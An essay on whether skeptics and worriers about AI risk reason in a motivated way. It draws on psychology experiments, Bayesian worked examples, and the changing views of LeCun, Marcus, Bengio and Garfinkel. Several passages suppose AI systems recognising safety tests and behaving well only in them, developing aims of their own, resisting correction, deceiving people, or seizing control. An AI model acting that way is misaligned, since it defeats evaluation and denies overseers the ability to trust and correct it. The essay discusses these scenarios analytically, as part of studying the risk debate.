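Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) found uneven scrutiny on a non-political subject. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants wetted a strip with saliva and watched to see if it turned green. They told one group that green meant they had the deficiency, and the other that it meant they didn't. The strip was plain paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

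Besides wishful thinking, the obvious explanation, there are at least two others. First, most young people who feel well have good reason to think they are healthy, so the bad news was more surprising. Second, the bad news called for action. A person who wrongly believes she is ill may go through pointless treatment, and using a second strip takes little effort. The same reasoning can justify checking an AI risk argument with special care, since acting on it could mean giving up valuable technology. But it doesn't justify leaving reassuring arguments unchecked, because wrongly accepting one could do even more harm.

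*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports the experiment closest to the AI debate, because its participants judged arguments. Students at Stony Brook University read arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control, taken from real interest groups. They rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, and accepted them uncritically while thinking up objections to the opposing ones. When they could choose what to read, they looked for arguments on their own side, and many finished with stronger attitudes than they started with.

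Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested whether that last result holds for the issues people care about most. They asked participants to name an issue they cared about deeply, and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about it. In two experiments modelled on Taber and Lodge's, participants who read a mixture of arguments for and against their position did not become more extreme. In a third, a paragraph of civil disagreement slightly weakened participants' attitudes. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments harshly attacked participants' positions.

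Taber and Lodge also reported that polarization was strongest among the most politically knowledgeable students. If that were generally true, AI experts might be especially good at explaining away unwelcome arguments. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand reached a different result in *Bayesian or biased?*, which compared people's beliefs after new political information with the beliefs that correct updating would have produced. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct beliefs, and there was little sign that they were better at distorting evidence to suit their politics. Political knowledge and analytic thinking are different, so both results could be right, but an observer has no good reason to suspect a skeptic more because he is clever.

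### Why a fair reader distrusts surprising results

If a woman's bathroom scale shows that she has gained twenty kilograms overnight, she will suspect the scale. She would suspect it just as much if it showed that she had lost twenty, so her distrust doesn't come from wanting to be thin. She knows roughly what she weighs, and a reading that far off is more likely to mean a broken scale than a real change in weight.

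Jonathan Koehler applied this reasoning to scientists in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). Science graduate students judged research reports to be better when the results agreed with their existing beliefs, and so did working researchers on opposite sides of the dispute over parapsychology. Koehler also showed that a reader who follows the rules of probability would do something similar.

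An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of being sound, and a sound study always reports the truth. A flawed study's result is a coin toss. A reader gives some claim a 5% chance of being true and has no preference about whether it is true.

Imagine 1,000 such claims, each with one study, where 50 of the claims are true and 950 are false. Of the 800 sound studies, 40 support their claim and 760 oppose it. The 200 flawed studies split evenly, with 100 on each side. In total, 140 studies support their claim and 860 oppose it, and each group includes 100 flawed studies. The reader should therefore put the probability that a study is flawed at 71% (100/140) if it supports the claim and 12% (100/860) if it opposes it.

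For a reader who starts by giving the claim probability p, the general formulas are:

P(flawed, if the study supports the claim) = 0.1 / (0.8p + 0.1)

P(flawed, if the study opposes the claim) = 0.1 / (0.8(1 − p) + 0.1)

| Reader's prior for the claim | Chance that a supporting study is flawed | Chance that an opposing study is flawed | Her belief in the claim after a supporting study |
|---|---|---|---|
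| 5% | 71% | 12% | 32% |
| 30% | 29% | 15% | 79% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 95% | 12% | 71% | 99% |

A reader from the first row and one from the last will disagree about which study is bad, much as Lord and colleagues' students did, even if neither wants a particular answer. People who supported the death penalty presumably already expected it to deter murder, so the uneven ratings in the classic experiments are poor evidence of motivated reasoning.

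In the same example, the reader who starts at 5% is right to think the supporting study is probably flawed, but she would be wrong to ignore it for that reason. The claim is true in 45 of the 140 cases where a study supports it (flawed studies are sometimes right by luck), so she should raise her belief in the claim to 32%. If she then reads an equally reliable study on the other side, the two cancel out and she should return to 5%, no more confident that the claim is false than she was before reading either.

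Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that two people can correctly move their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Suppose an AI system passes all of its safety tests, and that a safe system would do so 60% of the time. One reader thinks a dangerous system would pass them all only 20% of the time. Another thinks it would do so 90% of the time, because it would recognise the tests and behave well in them. If both readers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, the result should lower the first reader's estimate to 25% and raise the second's to 60%. To justify accusing either of them of bias, an observer would have to show that their view of how dangerous systems behave in tests is unreasonable.

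The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends another part of the behaviour in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People who examine unwelcome evidence more closely often find other ways to explain it, and some of those explanations are good. A reader who finds a good alternative explanation can't be expected to ignore it just because she was looking for one. Her judgment of what she found may be reasonable even though her search was one-sided. But if she knows it was one-sided, she should allow for what she would probably have found on the other side.

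### Separating wishes from expectations

The usual experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Randomly giving people one of two versions of a text isolates the effect of a motive only if nothing else relevant differs between the versions. In a design that Tappin and colleagues call Outcome Switching, researchers change a study's result but keep its methods. This fails the condition because it also changes how surprising the result is. Tappin and colleagues make a similar objection to Party Cues, in which the information stays the same but is endorsed by either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Changing the source also changes how far a sensible reader should trust the information, if she thinks one source is usually right and the other usually wrong.

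The second problem is easy to overlook in disputes about AI. Suppose a skeptic rejects an argument from an AI safety campaigner but takes the same argument seriously from a chip engineer. His reactions alone don't show whether he dislikes campaigners or thinks engineers know more about the subject.

Even a large body of evidence can leave it unclear whether harsher scrutiny comes from people's wishes or their expectations. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues defend a review of many experiments in which liberals and conservatives evaluated political information. They count people as biased if they are more charitable to information that favours their own side than the other. This is a reasonable way to measure double standards, but it would also count a reader as biased who had strong expectations and no wish for either side to be right.

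In Little and Nunnari's experiment with party endorsements, the order of the information made no difference, but participants still rated reasons that agreed with their existing beliefs as more persuasive. So uneven ratings can appear even when a more careful test finds no sign of the suspected motive.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove the effect of expectations. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, many of them politically sensitive. One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give their median, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

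The computer then told each participant either that the answer was greater than her guess or that it was less. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. She didn't know which source had sent it, and she earned more by judging accurately how likely it was to have come from True News.

Suppose she guessed 50 and the message is "greater than 50". The message came from True News if the answer is above 50, and from Fake News if it is below. She has just said that she considers these equally likely, so she learns nothing about the source from the message. The same is true of "less than 50". Each person's message is relative to their own guess, so whether they expected a rate of 80 or 30, their prior is no reason to trust one message more than the other. If people still trust the welcome message more, the most natural explanation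 is that they want it to be true.

Participants thought messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics, was larger among strong partisans, and appeared again in a second experiment a year later. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell between the two. This suggests people were both too trusting of good news and too suspicious of bad news.

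Thaler also checked several other explanations. If people had been cheering for their party instead of saying what they believed, their first guesses should already have been partisan, and they would have had no reason to move further in that direction. But they were more likely to change their guess to follow a welcome message than an unwelcome one. They might not have understood what a median is, but the gap was similar when their guess lay exactly halfway between the bounds they had given. It is hard to rule out that people answered too quickly at first and then moved towards their real, more partisan opinion when the second screen made them think again. But they spent almost the same time on good and bad news, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average.

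An effect of nine percentage points is real but modest. In the invented example, a prior of 5% alone produced a gap of 59 points between the two studies. The comparison is rough, because the messages in the experiment gave people no details to criticize. But it suggests that when a skeptic with a very low prior treats alarming and reassuring arguments very differently, his prior could explain much more of the difference than his wishes do.

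Another of Thaler's results suggests that people's wishes may have shaped the prior itself. On political topics, participants trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones, but there was no such gap on neutral topics. A false message always pushed them further in the direction in which they were already wrong. Thaler's explanation is that their wishes had helped to produce their mistaken guesses and then made them trust messages that reinforced the mistakes.

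The design would work for AI with few changes. Researchers could ask skeptics what percentage of machine learning experts in a particular survey gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and then tell them that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. If the skeptics reliably trusted "lower" more than "higher", their expectations about the survey couldn't explain the difference. But the result would be an average over many people. One person's answers to a few questions would vary too much to show whether he was biased.

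### A trend towards danger and a trend towards safety

Outside the laboratory, an observer has to work with ordinary arguments. Imagine two essays about AI, each based on a single chart. (Both charts are invented.) The first chart shows that the length of the tasks AI systems can finish without help has doubled every six months for five years. The author extends the line by six years and concludes that people will lose control of systems that run huge projects by themselves. The second shows that the rate at which AI systems ignore their instructions in tests has halved every six months for five years. Its author makes the same six-year extension and concludes that disobedience will almost disappear and people will stay in control. Each chart has ten data points, and both authors assume that the trend will continue and that what happens in tests will also happen outside them.

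Piet, who sells AI tutoring software, reads both. He calls the first essay naive and forwards the second to his investors. A friend defends him, saying that Piet sincerely puts the chance of loss of control at 5%, so he is naturally more suspicious of an essay that predicts it.

That defence justifies much of the extra scrutiny. If the essays were like the studies in the example, Piet should think the first was about six times as likely to be flawed as the second, so it would make sense for him to spend more time looking for a flaw there. And if he thinks the doubling depends on cheap chips and expects chips to become expensive, he has a reason to doubt the first trend that doesn't apply to the second.

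The defence doesn't cover an objection that applies equally to both essays. If Piet says that nobody can forecast six years ahead from ten data points, he has to say the same about the second essay. He can see the number of points on the chart, and an alarming conclusion doesn't make that number less adequate. But he can reasonably say "I expect this trend to level off" about the first essay alone, since he can't see the future of either trend and his prior gives him some reason to expect trouble with the first. Koehler's results fit this distinction. Scientists' existing beliefs influenced their general verdicts, such as how good the methods were overall, more than their specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

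Piet's prior also limits how much more suspicious he can reasonably be of one argument than of another. In the example, the ratio between the two chances of a flaw can't exceed the reader's odds against the claim, however reliable studies are. At 5% those odds are 19 to 1, so the difference can be very large. But if Piet tells a colleague that the chance of losing control is about 30%, the odds against are 7 to 3, and he can regard the alarming essay as at most 2.3 times as likely to be flawed as the reassuring one. His stated prior can't explain treating the first as certain rubbish and the second as solid. Real arguments are messier than these studies, so only a large mismatch means much, and it may mean that 30% was never his real opinion.

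People sometimes count a prior twice. Piet might decide that the first essay must be flawed because its conclusion is so unlikely, and then tell his investors that the poor quality of such essays shows there is little to worry about. He inferred the flaw from his belief that AI is safe rather than finding it in the essay, so he can't use it as additional support for that belief.

Kelly's point about searching applies here too. Suppose both essays contain the same statistical mistake, and Piet has an 80% chance of finding it in an hour's careful reading but only a 10% chance in a quick skim. If he spends an hour on the first essay and skims the second, there is a 72% chance that he will find the mistake only in the first. He will then truthfully report that he found an error in one essay and none in the other. His prior may explain why he read the first essay more carefully, but it doesn't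 justify treating the second as if he had checked it.

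## Do shifting objections show that the stated reasons are not the real ones?

When a skeptic of AI risk accepts an answer to one objection, raises another and stays as confident as before, people who worry about the risk tend to conclude that the first objection never mattered to her.

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky illustrates this inference from his own experience. People who heard his views on superintelligence would object that he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their true reason, because they didn't bring it up when he talked about human rationality, and he expected that if he got a PhD they would ask for a professorship instead. By a true reason he means whatever first caused someone to reject the idea, which might be only that it sounded like science fiction. He also cites Eric Drexler, whose critics wanted technical details of his vision of nanotechnology or told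 him to come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and earning the PhD, and Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics changed their minds.

Shifting objections don't by themselves show that the stated reasons are not the real ones. A bank may turn down a loan application because it lacks a payslip, then turn it down again because the payslip shows too low a salary, and both reasons are real. Similarly, a speaker's lack of a PhD can reduce someone's trust even if having one wouldn't be enough to win it. The two sides may also disagree about whether an objection has been answered. A skeptic who carries on as before because she thinks the answer is bad hasn't shifted, however good the answer seems to the person who gave it.

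Someone's real reason for objecting can differ from the stated one without being a wish. Yudkowsky lists nine sources of disagreement that are hard to communicate or expose. Six are things like specialist knowledge, intuitions that are hard to put into words, and habits of thought picked up from a profession. Only three involve motives, such as the fear of having a past mistake disproved. Ruth, the control engineer, may have learned something about machines in thirty years that she can't articulate, and may give a poor reason instead because somebody asked her for one.

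### What people do when an objection fails

Suppose Ruth also used to say that AI systems can't carry out plans lasting more than a few hours. Then a system runs a project for a month without help, and she accepts that she was wrong. She could now do any of four things.

A skeptic whose objection has failed could add an independent one, for example that companies would notice a system misbehaving and switch it off. People rarely list all their reasons at once, so someone with five objections will seem to be shifting to anyone who answers them one at a time. If she mentioned the new reason before the old one failed, that is some evidence that she didn't invent it as a replacement.

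She could retreat to a weaker claim, such as that AI can't carry out plans lasting several years. People who learn from their mistakes often do this. But the weaker claim supports her conclusion less, since a great deal can go wrong in a month.

She could replace the refuted reason with one that had never occurred to her. This is more suspicious, because she held the conclusion before she had the reason. Still, losing an argument makes honest people think again too, and some of the new reasons they find are good.

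Or she could concede the point in March and then tell a conference in June that AI can't plan beyond a few hours. This response is the hardest to excuse. She may have reused old slides, or she may have decided since March that the project wasn't really unaided. But if she changed her mind about the project, she should tell the audience about it and explain what was wrong with it.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell healthy changes of this sort from unhealthy ones. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, describes a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme faces facts it can't explain, so adjusting the belt is not in itself a fault. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers could suppose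 that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculate where to look. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained this afterwards.

Lakatos called a programme progressive if it leads to surprising predictions that come true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that the predictions must be ones that neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom would make. If Ruth retreats to "it will still make mistakes", she predicts nothing that a worried person would deny. People would learn something from her retreat if she instead predicted that AI systems would keep failing at month-long projects whenever two sensors disagree, and they did.

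Lakatos didn't intend this as a test of honesty. He thought people could stick with a degenerating programme and try to rescue it, and some programmes do recover. His only requirement was that they keep a public record of its successes and failures. He rejected Popper's demand that scientists specify in advance what would refute their theories, because he thought the question would have baffled some Newtonians as much as it did some Marxists. So a skeptic who can't say on the spot what would change her mind may be as reasonable as those Newtonians. But she violates Lakatos's requirement if she goes back to a refuted claim without mentioning the refutation.

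### How far an estimate should move

An example with invented numbers can illustrate an honest shift. Ruth thinks a catastrophe requires three things. She sees a 20% chance that someone will build AI that can run huge projects by itself. If that happens, she sees a 30% chance that the AI will develop aims of its own and resist correction. If it does, she sees a 10% chance that people will fail to stop it.

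0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Then a company builds the AI. The first number becomes 1, and Ruth's estimate should rise to 3%.

She can fairly say that two conditions remain and that she still considers a catastrophe very unlikely. She would also have called it very unlikely a year earlier, although her estimate of the risk is now five times as high. An observer who hears only her verdict can't tell whether she has updated, and needs to ask for a number, or at least whether she is more worried than before.

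If she still says 0.6%, she must have cut the combined chance of the other two conditions from 3% to 0.6%. She might have a reason to, for instance if the new AI has accepted correction in thousands of trials. Without such a reason, she breaks the same rule as an observer who counts every answer as proof of avoidance. Her estimate would have fallen to zero if AI of this kind had turned out to be impossible, so the arrival of such AI has to raise her estimate.

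Nadia, who is worried about AI, sees three independent routes to catastrophe: an AI system seizes control, a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, or people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. She gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, or about 27%

If researchers rule out one route, her estimate should fall to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. It falls by 8 points rather than 10 because in some of the futures where that route led to catastrophe, another would have caused it anyway.

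| | Ruth, as her conditions are met in turn | Nadia, as her routes are ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6% | 27% |
| After one | 3% | 19% |
| After two | 10% | 10% |

Losing one argument lowers Nadia's estimate by less than a third, while Ruth's goes up fivefold. So a worried person who stays worried after losing an argument may be updating correctly. This depends on the routes being independent, though. If all three rest on the same assumption about how fast AI will improve, and that assumption failed, she should lower her estimates for all of them.

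Nadia might also discover a new 10% route, which would bring her estimate back to 27%. Doing this once is legitimate. But if she finds new routes whenever she looks, she should sometimes find one when none of the old ones has failed, which would raise her estimate to 34%. If she finds new routes only after an old one fails, and they are always the right size to replace it, she is probably looking for reasons until she gets back to her number. The same applies to Ruth if she notices a fourth condition, with a one-in-five chance, the week after the first one is met.

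### Claims about what AI can't do

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. In November 2026 LeCun was still arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 新浪网 (Sina).

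That month a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, saw this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied by questioning whether an AI that still can't drive should be called superintelligent.

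LeCun was already contrasting AI systems with teenagers, who learn to drive in about twenty hours, in 2022, so he didn't adopt the driving objection because his example about tables had failed. The objection has weakened, because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But those taxis rely on specialised systems, and the model that helped with the proof can't drive one.

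LeCun's programme also passes part of Lakatos's test. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online in October 2026, in which a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Supporters of ever larger language models would hardly have predicted that. But the result has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe. LeCun expects other methods to produce human-level machines eventually, so the limits of text can delay Ruth's first condition but not prevent it.

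The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a longer record of such claims. In 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists an article from February 2025 on the failure of "pure scaling" to produce artificial general intelligence, and one from April 2026 on why AI won't take your job "(yet)". Editors often write the headlines, but the two later claims are weaker than the 2022 claim, since both could be true while AI improves very quickly.

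The post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* makes a more serious accusation than retreating. One commenter agreed that Marcus was frustratingly slow to update his views but had seen no sign of bad faith, and the post's author later wondered whether publishing it had been a good idea. Marcus has also publicly listed, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, tasks that he expected AI not to manage by the end of 2029. Critics found the tasks vague, but anyone can check the predictions.

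Marcus's case shows that such a record can be weak evidence that someone is avoiding AI risk arguments, because he doesn't dismiss the risk. One of his articles listed on Communications of the ACM's *Gary Marcus* page urges scientists, governments and companies to work together to reduce it, so a need to feel safe from AI systems doesn't explain why he underrates them.

Mathematics provides a more recent test. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, at least in the short term. The essay acknowledged that an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and mentioned Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The proof arrived about three months later, and "nowhere near" is now hard to defend.

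Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. No proof could refute this position. The idea is older than the paper, although it looks like a replacement reason because the paper appeared just as machines began to settle famous conjectures. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the same idea from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, long before any machine threatened his profession. The idea also concerns what mathematics is for, not what AI can do. A skeptic who used to say that AI would never prove important theorems, and who now says that theorems were never the point, has dropped a claim about AI's abilities, and her estimate of its dangers should reflect that.

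### From paperclips to trained networks

People worried about AI risk have changed their arguments too. Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, starts from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it. Much of the book's argument depends on that jump, which explains how one system could overpower all the others, why developers couldn't learn by trial and error, and why nobody would first catch weaker systems trying and failing to deceive people.

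Later writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI progress. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that AI systems with the wrong goals could gradually push human values aside even if progress is smooth. Others worried about misuse, wars between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski notes that these later arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and that some of them describe harms well short of extinction. He was also unsure which arguments motivated which people.

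Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who worked on AI risk himself, thought the older arguments had serious holes. In one well-known example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) objected that machine learning developers generally shape a system's behaviour with feedback while its abilities grow, rather than giving a goal to a finished mind. They can also teach it things that nobody knows how to spell out, such as how to recognise faces. Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. He thought its members should treat this as a warning sign because it may indicate motivated reasoning.

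One of the newer arguments is about trained networks. Garfinkel explained it to Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting other things, and many use contraception. Training might likewise give an AI system goals that happen to produce the right behaviour during training but lead it to behave differently in new situations. Garfinkel found this plausible but not worked out in much detail. He also thought that if progress is gradual, people should catch systems deceiving them in small ways long before any system could do so catastrophically.

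The usual reply to the charge of drift is that arguments about a technology ought to change when the technology does. Someone who worried about road safety in 1890 would have talked about bolting horses, and nobody would accuse her of rationalising if she talked about brakes in 1930. Most of the early writing on AI risk came before the rise of deep learning. A comment under Adamczewski's summary adds that the boundaries of the group have moved. Some people were already worried about misuse in 2010, and later the community began to count them as members. The group's average argument could therefore change without a single person changing hers. (The same is true of skeptics. A critic who takes one failed prediction from a linguist and the next from an economist hasn't caught anyone moving the goalposts.)

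The newer arguments also haven't replaced all the older ones. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, still treat the idea that advanced AI would seek power in pursuit of its goals as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. In Lakatos's terms, this idea belongs to the hard core, while the sudden jump was part of the protective belt. One problem with the idea is that an AI system, like most states, might want power but not enough to wipe anyone out, an objection the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to. But philosophers haven't refuted the core idea, so people who rely on it aren't returning to a discredited argument.

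The reply about changing technology explains why the reasons changed, but not why anyone should be as worried as before, since the new technology might have turned out safer than the imagined one. Some researchers concluded that it had. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that future systems will have the separate objective that many classic arguments assume, and expects developers to see problems coming and solve them. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. His concern about other dangers from AI had grown, but his overall concern had still fallen. He still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, and someone who heard only that opinion might have accused him of justification drift.

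*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human* describes how people who care most about the very long-term future have shifted their focus from extinction towards other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. Its author suggests some respectable causes, including faster AI progress, worries about the US government and better prospects for controlling AI systems, but also suspects sociological ones. If better prospects for control are part of the explanation, people who shifted should now think extinction less likely than they did ten years ago, and we can ask them whether they do.

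## What do anger, ridicule and fear show?

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, set aside warnings about AI for years before becoming one of the best-known people to give them. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, describes both his feelings and his thoughts about the subject.

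In 2019 Yoshua Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but didn't absorb what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He also had reasons not to worry. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, his laboratory's systems were too incompetent to seem threatening, and it was hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody could yet describe.

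When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, it had impressed him so much that he began to rethink his forecast for human-level AI, which he eventually cut to between 5 and 20 years. Accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his life's work. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone. He had a 20-month-old grandchild, and on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

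Bengio thinks human nature leads people in this position to push such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. But he calls the colleagues who disagree with him generally rational, and suspects bias on both sides, including in himself. In his view, people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the risk as science fiction both lack an open mind. He also suggests an explanation for the disagreement that doesn't involve motive. Two machine learning models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases unlike any in the data. Researchers forecasting machines that don't exist yet can likewise reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

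### How far to trust a convert

Kunda's review showed that people who reason towards a conclusion they want usually don't notice they are doing it. Bengio therefore probably didn't notice it in himself in 2019. He worked it out later, when he already thought his old view was wrong and wanted to know why he had held it.

Bengio's stated reasons might have been enough to explain why he dismissed the risk. Someone who expects human-level AI in fifty years has little cause for alarm, however much he loves his job. When ChatGPT undermined that forecast, Bengio changed his mind within months, as someone who had dismissed the risk for those reasons would. But his suspicion of his own motives has some support, because he had spent over two years trying to give neural networks better reasoning, and poor reasoning was one of the gaps that made human-level AI seem remote.

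His diagnosis has also become harsher over time. In 2023 he wrote that he had looked the other way while believing arguments that most of his field believed. By January 2026 he was calling this "motivated cognition" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). That October, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" so that he could keep doing the work he loved. He may have become franker, or the story may have become simpler with retelling. A simple story also suits a letter in which he asks researchers to examine their own motives. Still, it would have been more flattering to say only that the evidence had changed, so he probably isn't making the motive up.

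Bengio has also given more than one account of what changed his mind. In the 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he already knew some of the safety arguments but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild. He said "love, not fear" made him change course. Love for a grandchild is a good reason to spend more time on the question, or to find a 5% risk intolerable, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 20% rather than 5%. If it did raise his estimate, his new belief is open to the same suspicion as the old one. However, ChatGPT was real evidence, and thinking about his family may simply have made him face it.

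It would help to compare Bengio's account with one from somebody who became less worried. Garfinkel's estimate fell about tenfold, but he mostly discussed the arguments, not what it was like to stop believing them. The closest personal account is Bengio's own. In January 2026 he told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin", which he credited to his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI with no goals of its own.

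Bengio welcomed this conclusion because it relieved his despair and made his project more important. He had written in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". But he was optimistic only that people can build safe AI, and his optimism didn't extend to whether they will do so in time. In September 2026 he warned that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). Evidently, his wish for good news hadn't convinced him that the danger had passed.

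### Where a feeling can come from

Suppose Ruth, the control engineer, loses her temper when a friend says AI might kill everyone. She might be angry because the idea frightens her, and that fear might make her reject it. Or she might have already rejected the argument on its merits and be angry that people are scaring children with it. Or she might be angry because the friend told her that only a coward could disagree.

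| Source of Ruth's anger | What would calm her | What would then happen to her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She dreads the conclusion | Feeling less threatened by it | It would soften |
| She thinks the argument is bad and does harm | Becoming convinced that it is good | It would already have changed |
| Her friend insulted her | An apology | It would stay the same |

These sources can combine. An insult can also make Ruth less fair to the argument. In Velez and Liu's experiments, people's attitudes hardened only when the opposing arguments harshly attacked their position. An observer who taunts skeptics may therefore make them closed-minded and wrongly conclude that they already were.

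LeCun's anger could easily come from his view of the risk. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that company heads who say AI could kill everyone are doing great harm to a frightened public. If he is right about the risk, he has good reason to be angry.

Fear among people worried about AI risk is equally ambiguous. Forlini reports that some staff at leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could do serious harm. LeCun says that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. But someone who calmly examined the evidence and concluded that her work might kill millions would be distressed too. Her distress suggests she believes the conclusion, but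 it doesn't show how she reached it.

Someone who avoids a subject successfully may feel nothing when it comes up. Bengio felt good about his work for as long as he avoided thinking about its risks. In an invented example, 60 of 100 avoiders have put AI risk out of their minds and 40 are still trying to. When somebody raises the subject, 9 of the first group and 20 of the second get angry. Of 100 reasoned dismissers, 25 get angry, because they think the argument is harmful or because somebody has insulted them. The likelihood ratio for anger is then 29/25, or 1.16. An observer who starts at 50% for avoidance should rise to 54% if the skeptic gets angry and fall to 49% if he stays calm, so neither reaction is much evidence.

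### Easing the threat

An experimenter can learn more than an observer by reducing the threat people feel and seeing whether their judgment changes. Psychologists have done this with self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves before judging unwelcome evidence. In theory, people resist such evidence partly to protect their self-respect, so they should judge it more fairly just after being reminded of another reason to respect themselves.

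*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) reports three studies of students with strong political views. In the first, 72 students read a made-up scientific report attacking their position on the death penalty. Beforehand, some wrote about times when a quality they prized, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Those who had written about a prized quality responded more favourably to the report on a measure that combined several questions. But their overall attitude to the death penalty moved hardly any further, by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale compared with 1.56 for the others.

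The second study used a stronger affirmation. Eighty students took a test of how well they read other people. The experimenter told some of them that they had scored in the top 5% and gave the rest no result. After reading the hostile report, 62% of the praised students moved at least two points towards it on a seven-point scale, compared with 40% of the others.

In the third study, 64 students read a debate about abortion. They then wrote about either a value that was important to them or one that wasn't, and rated the debaters on nine-point scales. Students who had written about an unimportant value rated the debater on their own side 1.7 points higher than the opponent. The gap was 1.0 points among students who had written about an important value, mostly because they gave the debater on their own side lower ratings.

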